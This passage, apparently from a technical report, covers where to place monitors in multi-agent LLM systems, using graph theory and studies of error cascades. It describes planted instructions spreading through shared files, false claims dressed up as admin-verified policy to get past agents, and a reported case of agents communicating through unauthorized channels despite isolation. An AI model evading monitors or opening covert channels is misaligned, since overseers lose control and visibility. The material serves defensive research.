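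Representing a whole file as one node can create false links. If A, B and C each write to their own slot in a case file and only R reads the slots, a single node makes it look as though A's error could reach B and C. Giving each slot its own node removes these links. If every agent receives the whole file by default, the single node is correct.

### Common layouts, and the loops that a drawing hides

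Li and colleagues list chains, rings, hubs, hierarchies and meshes among the common layouts for agent systems. The table gives the decycling number of each layout, in nodes, for n agents (n ≥ 3). The last two columns show how many agents must have a monitor to break every directed loop if every linked pair can send messages in both directions.

| Layout | Undirected decycling number | Directed, all links two-way | Directed, six agents |
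|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | n/2, rounded down | 3 |
| Ring | 1 | n/2, rounded up | 3 |
| Star | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | from 1 to n/2, depending on shape | 1 to 3 |
| Full mesh | n−2 | n−1 | 5 |

As in the earlier teams of ten, any three agents left in a full mesh form a triangle.

The columns differ because two agents that answer each other form a directed loop. An error can go from one to the other and back, but the undirected drawing shows only a single line. Breaking the loop requires a monitor on at least one of the two agents. If all links are two-way, every link therefore needs a monitor on at least one end. *AgentsNet* suggests monitoring a set of agents that meets this condition.

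Undirected drawings can also give different answers for the same system. When the six agents share a file, drawing the file as a node gives a star, with a decycling number of 0. Drawing a link between every pair of agents instead gives a full mesh, with a decycling number of 4. With the arrows included, removing the file alone breaks every loop in the first drawing, and removing any five agents breaks every loop in the second. These results are consistent with the monitor counts above.

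A small change to the refund service has the same effect. If A can ask P to clarify a question, the network gains the link A→P and therefore the loop P→A→P. A monitor on R doesn't break that loop, so P is now the only single agent whose monitoring breaks every loop. The undirected drawing doesn't change, because it already has a line between A and P, so monitoring either P or R still appears to be enough.

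Ignoring direction can also introduce false loops. If R could never send a case back to P, no message could return to its sender. But the undirected drawing would still contain the loop P–A–R–B–P, and an algorithm would place a monitor to break it.

### Recording the channels that a run uses

*Airlock* records channels as agents use them. All messages, shared data and actions on the outside world pass through a local program that logs them, so the record doesn't depend on what agents report about themselves. The log contains three kinds of link. Data links show which output an agent received, session links connect successive steps that share a conversation or memory, and authority links connect an agent to any subtask it starts. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the program assumes the agent used everything it received, because including doubtful links is safer.

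In the *Airlock* tests, logging everything added between 165 and 836 milliseconds to a short handoff between agents. Whole workflows still finished within 8.5 percent of the time they took on A2A, Google's toolkit for connecting agents, because the agents' own work took much longer than the handoffs. Scale was a bigger problem, because the central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind events in a test with 63 agents spread over 63 simulated sites. A log like this can still show which links to include before the next run, but the current run may end before the log catches up.

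An operator without such a log may have to infer the network's layout from transcripts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, used an LLM to identify whether a system was layered, centralised, decentralised or built around a shared message pool. It was right for 94 percent of 851 existing transcripts. But each framework in that collection used only one layout, so the LLM could have identified the layout from the framework's style. When the team built all four layouts in the same framework, accuracy fell to 76 percent. For shared pools, where a single monitor could replace the most others, it fell from 99 to 57 percent, the lowest of the four layouts.

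Identifying the layout is easier than finding every link. The LLM in that study lists at most 24 relations per transcript, fewer than the 30 links among six agents that share a file. A transcript also shows only what happened in that run, so R→P would be missing from any run in which R approved the refund immediately.

Other methods try to recover which earlier information each step depended on. *GraphTracer* (2025) maps how agents cite and build on earlier information, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) can link steps that are far apart in a log. These maps are too incomplete to replace the declared graph, but they are useful for checking it. Suppose X's payment clearly depended on a figure from A, but the figure's only route in the declared graph is through R's approval, which contained no amount. The operator has then probably left a channel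 out of the declared graph.

### New agents and undeclared channels

Some agents do not exist when the run begins. LangGraph's Send feature runs the same step once for each item in a list, and the length of the list may not be known until the run is under way. If P used Send to start one worker for each item in an order, a single node in the declared graph could stand for 12 workers in one run and 40 in the next. Another feature, Command, lets a step choose the next step while it runs. LangGraph draws these edges from a list of possible destinations that LangChain asks developers to provide, so an incomplete list can leave edges out of the drawing.

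*Airlock* logs the link from a parent to a new subtask in the same operation that starts the subtask. An operator can then add the subtask's other channels, including every store it can read or write. *Agentproof* warns that its checks may no longer hold if someone adds agents during a run and does not check the new graph. A monitor placement may also become invalid in that case.

Agents can also communicate through routes that nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in its internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 communicated through unauthorized channels, although they were meant to be isolated from one another. An agent can therefore influence others that it has no path to in the declared graph.

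To allow for this, an operator can start from what each agent has permission to reach instead of what its designer expected it to use. Any service that one agent can write to and another can read becomes a node, even if neither has used it that way. If this makes the graph so dense that it needs too many monitors, removing permissions may be more practical than adding monitors. In the file example, for instance, removing write access for all six agents removes all 30 links between them. A filter like the one Zhang and colleagues used can enforce the remaining permissions, but only for messages that pass through it.

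## Measuring how failures spread between agents

A complete message graph shows where a failure could go, but not how often it goes there. Percolation theory can give each link a probability of carrying the failure, but it still assumes that one corrupted neighbour can be enough to corrupt an agent and that links act independently. Agents that compare several inputs, or check them against other evidence, don't fit these assumptions.

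The limit of C holds no matter how the agents respond, so measuring how failures spread matters most when an operator can't place the full set of monitors and has to choose which links to cut first.

### One false report out of three

Suppose, for this comparison only, that workers A, B and C all look up the price of the $48 kettle and send it to reviewer R. The table gives the chance that R accepts a price of $480 when one, two or all three workers report it.

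| How R treats its inputs | One false report | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link transmits the error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each link transmits it with a chance of 0.37 | 37% | 60% | 75% |
| R accepts a price that at least two workers report | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R checks the order record nine times out of ten | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second row uses the figure that Xie and colleagues estimated for a decentralised group. Each false report has a 63 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail is 0.63³, or 25 percent. The third row uses a threshold rule, and in the fourth, the receiver corrects errors using its own evidence. The threshold rule is the safest of the four if only A is wrong, but it is as bad as certain transmission if B makes the same mistake.

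In the actual service, only A looks up the price, so R has nothing to compare it with. After a second round, a threshold rule would count three votes for $480, even though all three originate with A. The three workers and X have only one input each, so checking whether inputs agree can protect only R and P.

### Links with a chance of transmission

Xie and colleagues model the second rule over many rounds. Let s_i(t) be the chance that agent i is corrupted in round t. Let β be the chance that a corrupted agent misleads a given reader in one round, and δ the chance that a corrupted agent recovers. Then

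s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β × s_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose output i reads. The first term covers agents that stay corrupted, and the second covers agents that become corrupted in this round.

To estimate β and δ, the team gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 runs for each layout. This test produced the earlier figures for β, 0.92 in a one-way chain and 0.37 in a group where all five agents read each other. β was 0.85 in a chain with a few return links and 0.67 in a star. δ was never above 0.025.

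The fitted curves differed from the observed ones by only 3 to 7 percentage points, but this is limited support because each fit adjusted two parameters to match four points. The fits also started every agent at the same average level, so they did not test whether the graph can be used to predict which agents fail. Recovery may have been so rare because a codeword is not a claim, so agents had no reason to reject it.

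When the team refitted the model to logs of planted false claims, the model's typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. β now ranged from 0.22 to 0.985. Between the two star-shaped systems, β was about twice as high in LangGraph (0.47) as in CrewAI (0.22).

The wording of a false claim also affected how often it reached the final output. A plainly inserted claim usually didn't reach it. When the claim sounded like company policy or something an administrator had verified, it reached the output in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32 to 52 percent in CrewAI. The chance that a link transmits an error therefore depends on how the error is worded. An operator has to measure that chance for the kinds of error that matter, because a figure based on clumsy errors will understate how often persuasive ones spread.

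### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of other agents that one corrupted agent corrupts directly. A failure tends to grow at first if this number is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. Monitors lower the number by an amount that depends on how much they catch.

If each link in the refund service passes on an error half the time, P corrupts 1.5 agents on average, R corrupts 1, I and the workers corrupt 0.5 each, and X corrupts none. The average across agents is 0.64, but this weights all agents equally, and errors reach some agents more often than others. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) instead uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries are the expected number of times one agent corrupts another.

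For the refund service, the eigenvalue is 0.72. If every link transmitted, one trip from P through the workers and R back to P would turn one corruption into three. The trip takes three steps, so the growth per step would be the cube root of 3, or 1.44. Each link transmits with a probability of one half, which halves the growth to 0.72. This calculation counts R three times, once for each worker that can corrupt it, although R is a single agent. The eigenvalue therefore overstates how many different agents a failure can reach in a small system with shared readers.

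If every agent has k neighbours, the formula becomes

reproduction number = q × τ × k,

where q is the chance that an agent adopts an error it receives, and τ is the average number of times a corrupted agent sends the error over each link before it stops.

More links mean a higher reproduction number, but they also give each agent more opinions to compare. Niu and colleagues work out what happens if each opinion is right 65 percent of the time, independently of the others, and agents take a majority vote. An agent then needs 17 opinions, its own and those of 16 neighbours, to be right 90 percent of the time. With 32 agents and τ = 0.12, the outcome depends on how easily agents adopt errors:

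- If they adopt a third of the errors they receive, 16 to 24 links per agent give enough accuracy and keep the reproduction number below 1.
- If they adopt two thirds, no network does both.

In simulations of the first case, increasing the links per agent from 16 to 30 raised the chance of an outbreak among at least seven agents from 5 to 20 percent.

The reproduction number does not depend on density if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, so that doubling the number of readers halves the effect on each. If the total influence is b, the reproduction number is q × b for every layout in which each agent has at least one reader. The layout can still affect the size of outbreaks. With the reproduction number fixed at 1.2, the chance of an outbreak in the simulations varied between 16 and 28 percent.

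When an agent sends the same report to everybody, each reader gets the whole text, so adding readers adds risk instead of dividing the agent's influence. P's influence is closer to a fixed total when P sends each worker a different question and only one question contains the error.

### A few agents do most of the spreading

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) presents simulations of 30 personal assistants that never message each other. Their users exchange files, and a planted instruction can pass from a file into an assistant's memory and from there into the next file. In 12 runs with four different models, the instruction reached between 60 and 100 percent of the assistants. Those it reached early passed it to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, though an average can hide large differences between assistants. This average fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out.

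Fifty-three percent of the corrupted agents corrupted no others. The most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of the transmissions, and each of the three largest spreaders was the most widely read agent in its run. One file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run, over 41 time steps. These results support an operator placing monitors first on the agents and files that have the most readers.

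Lack of contact was the main limit on the spread. In a larger set of smaller simulations, an assistant that read a corrupted file adopted the instruction 69 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 percent of the files that unaffected assistants read were corrupted. The adoption rates are close to percolation's assumption that one contact is enough. Ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily, since the researchers had refined the instruction until it spread well.

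### Agents that wait for others to agree

Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured threshold behaviour directly in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They asked a small model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post, and told it how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of sharers.

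When one of three accounts had shared a post about gun rights, the model shared it 82 percent of the time. Under the same condition, it shared each of three other posts at most 23 percent of the time. The model therefore came close to the one-contact rule for the gun rights post but usually needed more than one sharer for the others.

An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on both how many contacts it had and how many of them had already shared the post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, the chance was at most 1 percent. When 20 of 100 had, the chance was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had, while an agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18. A hub that behaves like this seldom fails because of a single corrupted neighbour, so percolation overstates how easily one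 failure can spread to it.

A standard cascade model using the measured responses closely matched simulations with 1,000 LLM agents. When Baumann and Starnini ignored the number of contacts, the predictions for networks with large hubs missed the final size of the cascade by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Their agents had no memory and were sharing opinions, so the figures may not apply to factual errors. An operator can still use the method for factual errors by putting the same kind of question to a single agent many times before connecting it to others.

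Hubs have a large influence once they promote the wrong choice. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates 10,000 agents that meet in pairs and try to choose the same word from two options. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and chooses according to probabilities extracted from one of four older LLMs. After the population settled on one word, the researchers added agents that always used the other and looked for the smallest group that could make everyone switch.

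| Where the stubborn agents sit | Share needed, network with strong hubs | Share needed, more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few links | 35% | 15% |

These figures are medians over models and word pairs. On the network with strong hubs, about 260 well-placed agents could have the same effect as 1,600 placed at random. The experiment concerns conventions, where neither word is correct, and the stubborn agents never switch words. A mistaken agent that listens to its neighbours would have less effect.

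Under rules like these, adding links can make it easier or harder for a change to spread. With probabilities from Phi-4, overturning the word that the population preferred took 29 percent of agents when everyone could meet everyone, but only 13 percent when each had four neighbours. With Llama 3.1, it took 24 percent in the fully connected network and 31 percent in the sparse one. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, extra links made cascades easier to start for three of the four posts. An operator therefore can't assume that removing links will make a system safer without knowing how the agents respond.

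### Receivers with evidence of their own

Niu and colleagues also tested correction, using six copies of the model grok-4.3. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and the neighbour's false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed the more reliable source or, if the two were equally reliable, answered that they were unsure, so only the agents with private sources rated 0.74 or 0.78 accepted the false report.

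The first agent corrupted an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others when it had two, four and five neighbours, which is exactly a third of its neighbours each time. These figures follow from the experiment's design, because the stated reliabilities determined every answer. They don't show how often agents catch errors when they aren't told how reliable their sources are.

The experiment still clearly shows how correction limits a cascade. In the 12 tasks that the team followed to the end, the error reached 20 percent of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33 percent when each had four or five. With five neighbours, all agents are connected and hear the false report directly, so the 33 percent must be all those that would accept it, and four neighbours were enough to reach them. Although the reproduction number was above 1, two thirds of the other agents never adopted the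 error.

If R always checks the order record, a monitor on R adds little protection against wrong prices, however central R is. The monitor would still help with errors that checking the record wouldn't catch, such as a misreading of the refund policy.

Correcting an error later leaves more corrupted work to undo. In one workflow that Xie and colleagues tested, a correction at step 2 came after an average of one round of corrupted work, compared with 3.9 rounds for a correction at step 6.

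### When an agent can recover and fail again

The non-backtracking matrix leaves out walks that return immediately to the agent they just came from. This is appropriate if corrupted agents stay corrupted. Suppose agent A has the wrong price and passes it to agent P, which A can also ask to clarify a question. If P sends the wrong price back, nothing changes, because A already had it.

Now suppose someone corrects A but not P. The next question from P mentions a $480 kettle, and A adopts the error again from the agent it misled. The return trip now matters, so the calculation needs the ordinary adjacency matrix, which has one row and one column for each agent and a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output. Xie and colleagues use this matrix. In their model, a small failure grows if

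β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

In the original refund service, no pair of agents sends messages in both directions, so both matrices give 1.44 when link direction is included. Adding the link A→P leaves the non-backtracking value at 1.44 but raises ρ to 1.67.

The difference is much larger in a star, such as a coordinator that exchanges messages with 100 workers. The undirected graph has no cycles, so the non-backtracking value is 0, but ρ is the square root of 100, or 10. If an error has a 5 percent chance of crossing each link in a round, the model predicts growth unless corrupted agents have at least a 50 percent chance of recovering each round. The model treats the agents' states as independent, which overstates how often the error returns to the agent that sent it, but the error can still keep passing back and forth through the coordinator.

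A low eigenvalue does not make a system safe either. In a one-way chain, the eigenvalue ρ is 0, so the formula predicts no growth, yet in the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues tested, the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents on average. The eigenvalue describes how a failure develops as it keeps circulating, but a failure can spread through a chain in a single pass. The team calls its criterion a heuristic and does not offer it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

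Shared files make repeated corruption more likely. *Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that wiping an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next corrupted file can restore the instruction. In the refund service, A can pick up the wrong price again after being corrected if that price is still on file.

### How much position in the graph explains

An error can spread much further from a hub than from a leaf. Xie and colleagues planted an error in either the coordinator or a worker of two star-shaped systems. Errors planted in the coordinator spread to every agent in both systems. When the error started in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. However, each system had only about four agents and one obvious hub.

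Finer predictions are harder. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, shifted the values that one agent expressed, such as its support for national security, and measured how far the system's final answers moved. They compared the results with a simple score for each case:

score = sensitivity × share of output agents within reach ÷ (1 + number of inputs),

where the reach and the inputs are those of the altered agent, and sensitivity is how strongly a single agent responds to others on that value.

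Across 144 combinations of value, layout and position, the correlation between the score and the actual effect was 0.34, so the score explained about 12 percent of the variation. The correlation was 0.67 in meshes and 0.52 in chains, but −0.23 in stars, where higher scores tended to go with smaller effects. One possible reason is that the formula lowers a hub's score for having many inputs.

The score combines position with measured sensitivity, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of position. The 88 percent of the variation that the score doesn't explain also includes noise and faults in the formula. Still, the result gives little support for choosing monitors by simple graph statistics. The average effect could also be misleading, because the worst-affected output agent typically moved about 2.4 times as far as the average one.

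Measuring each agent's response and following it through the workflow seems to work better. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, estimated how much of an error in each agent's input survives in its output, then combined these estimates along the links used in a run. Across six kinds of workflow, the predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means identical order. A regression that predicted the final effect directly reached 0.47.

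We can use the same idea to weight the links in the message graph. If A's errors mislead R 40 percent of the time, and R then misleads X 90 percent of the time, about 36 percent of A's errors reach X along that path. So two paths with the same number of links can deserve very different priority.

### Failures with a common cause

Agents can also fail together without passing errors to each other. Suppose a customer bought the kettle on 3 April, which the order shows as 03/04, and asks for a refund on 20 April under a 30-day policy. Workers A, B and C all run on a model that reads the date as 4 March. Each sees the original order and concludes that the purchase was 47 days ago, so R receives three findings that support a refusal. Even if monitors blocked every message between agents, all three workers would still have the wrong date.

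Comparing agents' answers catches fewer mistakes when those mistakes have a common cause. If three workers each make the same mistake in 1 percent of cases, independently, at least two of them make it in about 3 cases out of 10,000. If they share the flaw completely, all three make it in 1 case out of 100, and a rule that requires two matching reports never catches it. The majority vote that Niu and colleagues analyse has the same weakness. Seventeen independent opinions raise accuracy from 65 to 90 percent, but accuracy stays at 65 percent if all seventeen are copies of one opinion.

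In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, all agents in a run used the same model's probabilities, and their shared leaning toward one word usually determined which word won. Every run reached agreement for 42 combinations of model and word pair, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network. In some populations based on Llama 3.1, an established word lost its dominance even with no stubborn agents present. These agents did influence each other, so the change did not come purely from a common cause, but no particular agent had to start it.

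A shared cause can look just like a cascade in a log, because in both cases several agents make the same mistake within a short time. To tell them apart, an operator can give every agent inputs known to be correct and see which agents still fail. If several still make the same mistake, it didn't come from their neighbours. A faulty document that all of them read is another shared cause, so Yu and colleagues test errors that reach every agent sharing an input separately from errors that reach only one.

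Fixing a shared flaw means changing what the agents have in common. In the refund service, the shop could store dates in an unambiguous format, or have one worker use a different model. A different model helps only if it doesn't misread the date the same way.

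## Deciding what the monitors must cut

Monitors on links can do little about a flaw that all the agents share. For failures that spread from one agent to another, the operator has to decide what the monitors should achieve before an algorithm can choose where to put them. "Stop failures from spreading" is too vague, because it could mean several things that would require monitors on different agents.

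| Goal | Smallest set in the refund service |
|---|---|
| Break every loop | P or R |
| Leave no connected piece of more than two agents | P and R |
| See every message | P and R |
| Block every route from another agent to executor X | R |
| Detect a fault and locate it | Depends on which faults the operator wants to tell apart |

With seven agents, the first four answers differ by at most one monitor, but in a larger system they can differ by hundreds. The earlier example had 100 teams of ten, where all members of a team talk to each other and only the leads talk to other teams. Suppose every link runs both ways, and an executor outside the teams takes orders from one lead. Breaking every directed loop then takes 900 monitors, because any two unmonitored teammates form a loop. Seeing every message also takes 900, leaving pieces of at most nine agents takes 100, and blocking every route to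 the executor takes one. These are exact minimums, so a better algorithm can't reduce them.

### Why P and R tie for loops but not for payments

All three loops in the refund service pass through both P and R, so a monitor on either one breaks all three. The next table shows which agents a single fault can still corrupt if the monitor is perfect and every link transmits. The table counts only unmonitored agents, like the guarantee for dismantling sets.

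| Fault starts in | Corrupted with a monitor on P | Corrupted with a monitor on R |
|---|---|---|
| I | I | I, P, A, B, C |
| P | (monitored) | P, A, B, C |
| A | A, R, X | A |
| B | B, R, X | B |
| C | C, R, X | C |
| R | R, X | (monitored) |
| X | X | X |

Each column adds up to 13 over six starting points, so the mean is 13/6, or about 2.2 agents, for both placements. The worst case is three agents if the monitor is on P and five if it is on R. An operator who considered only outbreak size would choose P.

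The two means are equal because reversing every arrow in the refund service, then swapping I with X and P with R, gives back the same graph. Every route that survives a monitor on P therefore has a mirror image that survives a monitor on R, so an average over all agents is the same for either placement.

But unlike I, X pays out money, so the two are not interchangeable. A fault in A, B, C or R can reach X if the monitor is on P, but no fault from another agent can reach X if the monitor is on R. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of a fault in any given case, and every fault spreads as far as it can. With the monitor on P, faults would start in or reach X in about 4.9 percent of cases. With the monitor on R, X would have faults in only 1 percent of cases, and all of them would start in X itself.

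The monitor on R also has a drawback. If agent I misreads the customer's message, five agents can work from the wrong facts. That wastes some work if they forget the case afterwards, but if they keep notes, the next customer's case may start from the same error.

### Breaking directed loops

A directed feedback vertex set is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no directed cycle. The remaining agents can then be ordered so that each sends messages only to later ones. With R removed, for example, the order I, P, A, B, C, X works.

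The earlier stripping test for loops needs one change here. After removing the set, the test repeatedly deletes any agent with no incoming links or no outgoing links, instead of any agent with a single link. The set qualifies if no agents are left.

An agent can lie on a loop only if it is in a strongly connected component, a group in which each agent can reach every other by following the arrows. In the refund service, these agents are P, A, B, C and R. In *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016) found that real networks with a larger share of their nodes in such components tended to have larger feedback vertex sets. The method they studied controls the feedback vertex set and any nodes with no inputs. This meant controlling more than half of all nodes in the networks that mapped contacts inside organisations, where over 93 percent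 of nodes were in these components, but only between 1 and 18 percent in gene networks.

Most of the real networks also needed more nodes than random networks with the same degrees, because they contained more short loops. The earlier prediction of 175 monitors per 1,000 agents was for random networks, so it could be far too low for agents organised like an office.

A one-way pipeline needs no monitors under this goal. If R could never send a case back to P, the empty set would be a feedback vertex set for the refund service. But a misreading by I could still travel through P, the workers and R to X, and X could pay the wrong amount.

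Breaking loops only prevents an error from returning to agents it has already passed through, which helps when the repeat rounds cause the harm. In the $480 kettle case, the wrong price gained two apparent confirmations in its second round. The message that Microsoft Research's testers planted used up model calls because it kept circulating. Without loops, a chain of messages can pass through each agent at most once, so it must end.

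### Limiting how far one fault can reach

Dismantling caps the number of agents that one fault can corrupt. In the refund service, monitors must be on both P and R to leave pieces of at most two agents.

This ceiling ignores the direction of the arrows, so following it can put monitors in the wrong places. Suppose the operator monitors P and X. The piece containing A, B, C and R has four agents, which exceeds the ceiling. But the workers send messages only to R, and R sends messages only to P and X. A fault in a worker can corrupt only that worker and R, and a fault in R can corrupt no other unmonitored agent, so both faults stay within the limit of two.

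An operator can therefore follow the arrows out from each agent and count the unmonitored agents a fault could reach. Any set of monitors that passes the undirected test also passes this one, and so do some sets that fail the undirected test. The directed count suits harms that grow with each corrupted agent, as when each agent could damage a separate customer database.

### Seeing every message

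A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. In the refund service, P and R form a vertex cover. No single agent can cover every edge, because I→P and R→X share no agent.

Monitors placed on a cover can check every message only if they read what their agents receive as well as what they send. The monitors described so far check only what an agent sends. On P and R, they would check five of the nine links and miss the four that carry messages from I to P and from the workers to R. Reading inputs would also let R's monitor compare A's figure of $480 with the order record before R used it.

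*AgentsNet* suggests monitoring a "minimal" cover, which means that no member can be dropped without leaving a link unseen. A minimal cover is not necessarily the smallest possible. P, A, B, C and X also form a minimal cover, but it takes five monitors instead of two.

The agents in that benchmark had to agree on a cover by exchanging messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models tested in 2025, solved 73 percent of the puzzles on networks of 4 to 16 agents, and none of the others solved more than half. An operator who has the whole graph does not need to leave the choice to the agents.

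Removing the agents in a cover removes every link, so it also breaks every loop and isolates the remaining agents. A cover is the right goal if the operator fears that agents will coordinate in secret, or needs a complete record for an investigation. It can require many more monitors than breaking loops does. A one-way chain of 1,000 agents has no loops to break, so that goal needs no monitors, but covering its links takes 500.

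### Blocking every route to an action

A separator is a set of nodes that includes at least one node on every directed path from given origins to given targets. If the target is X and a fault may start in any other agent, R alone is a separator, because X receives input only from R.

A monitor on X's output could also block a wrong payment, and it would catch X's own mistakes, which a monitor on R cannot. If monitors were perfect, X would be the better place to block wrong payments. In practice, the payment order may contain only an amount and an account number, while R's approval comes with the findings that justify it. A monitor on X would have to look up the findings before it could judge the payment. The rest of this comparison assumes that the check must happen before X receives its instructions.

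Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, gives the size of the smallest separator. For an origin and a target with no direct link between them, the smallest number of nodes that block every path equals the largest number of paths that share no node except their two ends. Each of those paths needs its own monitor, so the separator can't be smaller, but it is surprising that it never has to be larger.

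Three simple paths run from I to X, one through each worker, and all three go through both P and R. Any two of them share an agent, so one monitor is enough. If the operator fears only hostile text from customers, which enters at I, P and R tie again. But if A, B and C can also make mistakes, a monitor at P no longer blocks every route.

If a failure can start at any agent except X, no algorithm is needed to place the monitors. Each agent that sends messages directly to X must have one, because its own faults can reach X without passing through another agent. Monitoring all of these agents is also enough. A calculation is useful when the operator trusts some agents not to start a failure, or when some monitors cost more than others.

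1. Split each agent into an entrance and an exit, joined by a pipe whose capacity is the cost of a monitor on that agent.
2. Turn every message link into a pipe with unlimited capacity.
3. Connect a source to the entrance of every agent where a failure might start, and connect the entrance of every executor to a drain.
4. Find the largest possible flow from the source to the drain. It equals the cost of the cheapest separator, and the full pipes at the bottleneck show which agents to monitor.

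*PACE* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation within a single tool-calling agent, but cuts links instead of nodes. In its graphs, the minimum cut is always either the tool call or the arguments that data from the unwanted sources can reach, and one pass through the graph is enough to choose between them. According to the paper, the minimum cut is not always useful, because the operator can rarely cut the arguments alone when a model has chosen the call.

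Standard flow algorithms solve the general problem quickly even for thousands of agents. Finding the smallest directed feedback vertex set is NP-hard, as Zañudo and colleagues note, partly because loops have no counterpart to Menger's theorem. Suppose three agents all exchange messages with each other. A loop needs at least two agents, so any two loops share an agent, yet breaking every loop takes two monitors. The number of separate loops is therefore only a lower limit on the number of monitors needed.

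Breaking loops means cutting every agent off from itself, which imposes a separate condition for each agent. A separator has to meet only one condition, that no origin can reach any target, however many executors there are. But if the rules differ by pair, for example if customer text must not reach the payment agent and fraud data must not reach the email agent, the problem becomes NP-hard in general.

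A single separator gives the operator one chance to stop the harm. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) ask how to give several agents that chance. In their model, a system has "k-oversight" if, on every path to a harmful outcome, at least k agents each had, at some point, a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. They prove that if any way of dividing the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too, and they give a fast algorithm that finds one.

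Their example has six factories around three lakes, and each factory can dump its waste into either of two lakes. The fish in a lake die if four factories dump waste into it. If one AI agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three, each agent can keep all the fish alive by spreading its own waste evenly across the lakes, whatever the other does.

This is a stricter test than being on the route. Worker A is on a route to X, but a correct price from A can't stop R from approving the wrong refund. R passes the test only if it can refuse the refund. The model's graph shows decisions, not messages, so an operator would have to draw it separately.

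### Detecting a fault instead of stopping it

Monitors that only read may be cheaper and never delay the work, but someone has to infer from their records whether another agent has failed, and which one.

A theorem from mathematical biology appears to specify exactly where to put the monitors. In *Dynamics and control at feedback vertex sets. I*, Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues (2013) studied networks such as those of genes that switch each other on and off. They proved that observing a directed feedback vertex set is enough to determine what the whole network does in the long run.

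Kondo, in *An Extension of the Fiedler-Mochizuki Theory for Regulatory Networks of ODEs*, sets out the conditions. Each node k has a level z_k that changes according to

dz_k/dt = F_k(t, z_k, levels of the nodes that feed k).

The functions must be smooth, all levels must eventually stay within fixed bounds, and each node's response to its inputs must be bounded. Each node must also decay, meaning that raising z_k alone makes z_k grow more slowly or fall faster. A node that doesn't decay counts as having a loop to itself, so it has to be in the observed set. Under these conditions, if two runs of the system converge to each other on a feedback vertex set, they do so at every node.

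The simplest node that decays follows dz/dt = −z + u, where z is the node's level and u is its input. If two runs have the same input but start from different levels, the difference between them shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. Without the −z term, the difference would stay constant.

The proof applies this fact one node at a time. Suppose two runs of a gene network wired like the refund service come to agree at R. I has no inputs, so decay removes any difference there. P gets input only from I and R, so its difference dies out next. The differences in the workers then die out too, and X follows R. If the unobserved nodes contained a loop, the proof would have no node in that loop to start from.

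*Theoretical approaches for the dynamics of complex biological systems* (2016) also gives the converse. If observing a set of nodes is enough for every system with the same links, that set must be a feedback vertex set. A smaller set can be enough only if the observer knows something about how the nodes respond.

The theorem also has a version for control. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) states that forcing a set of nodes to follow a desired long-run pattern makes the rest follow, for every allowed choice of functions, if and only if the set is a feedback vertex set. In a 21-node model of the mouse body clock, controlling seven nodes determines the other 14. Zañudo and colleagues add that the set must also include any nodes with no inputs that the outside world can change. In the refund service, new customer messages keep arriving at I, so the set would have to be I and either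 P or R. In a one-way chain, it would be only the first agent.

### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

Agents work in separate steps instead of changing continuously, but this doesn't necessarily rule out the approach. *Dominant Vertices in Regulatory Networks Dynamics* (Luna and Ugalde, 2007) proves a related result for networks that change in steps, where observing a "dominant" set of nodes is eventually enough to determine the state of the rest. *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks* (Newby, Zañudo and Albert, 2023) applies the control version to nodes that are either on or off.

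Other conditions cause more trouble:

- **Randomness.** An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so two runs can agree at R while A makes a mistake in only one of them.
- **Memory.** Decay means that an agent eventually forgets where it started. An agent that reads only its current inputs forgets at once, but one with a permanent memory may never do so. Such an agent must itself be observed, and if all seven agents keep permanent notes, the operator has to observe all seven.
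- **Delay.** In one of Kondo's examples, a node decays according to its own level from 1.57 time units earlier. It can then swing back and forth forever while the observed node stays still. With a delay of 1, observing the other node is enough again. An agent that corrects itself from out-of-date notes might behave like the first case.
- **Time.** The theorem describes what happens after an unlimited time and says nothing about how long that takes. A refund case may last two rounds, and X can pay out long before any difference has died away.

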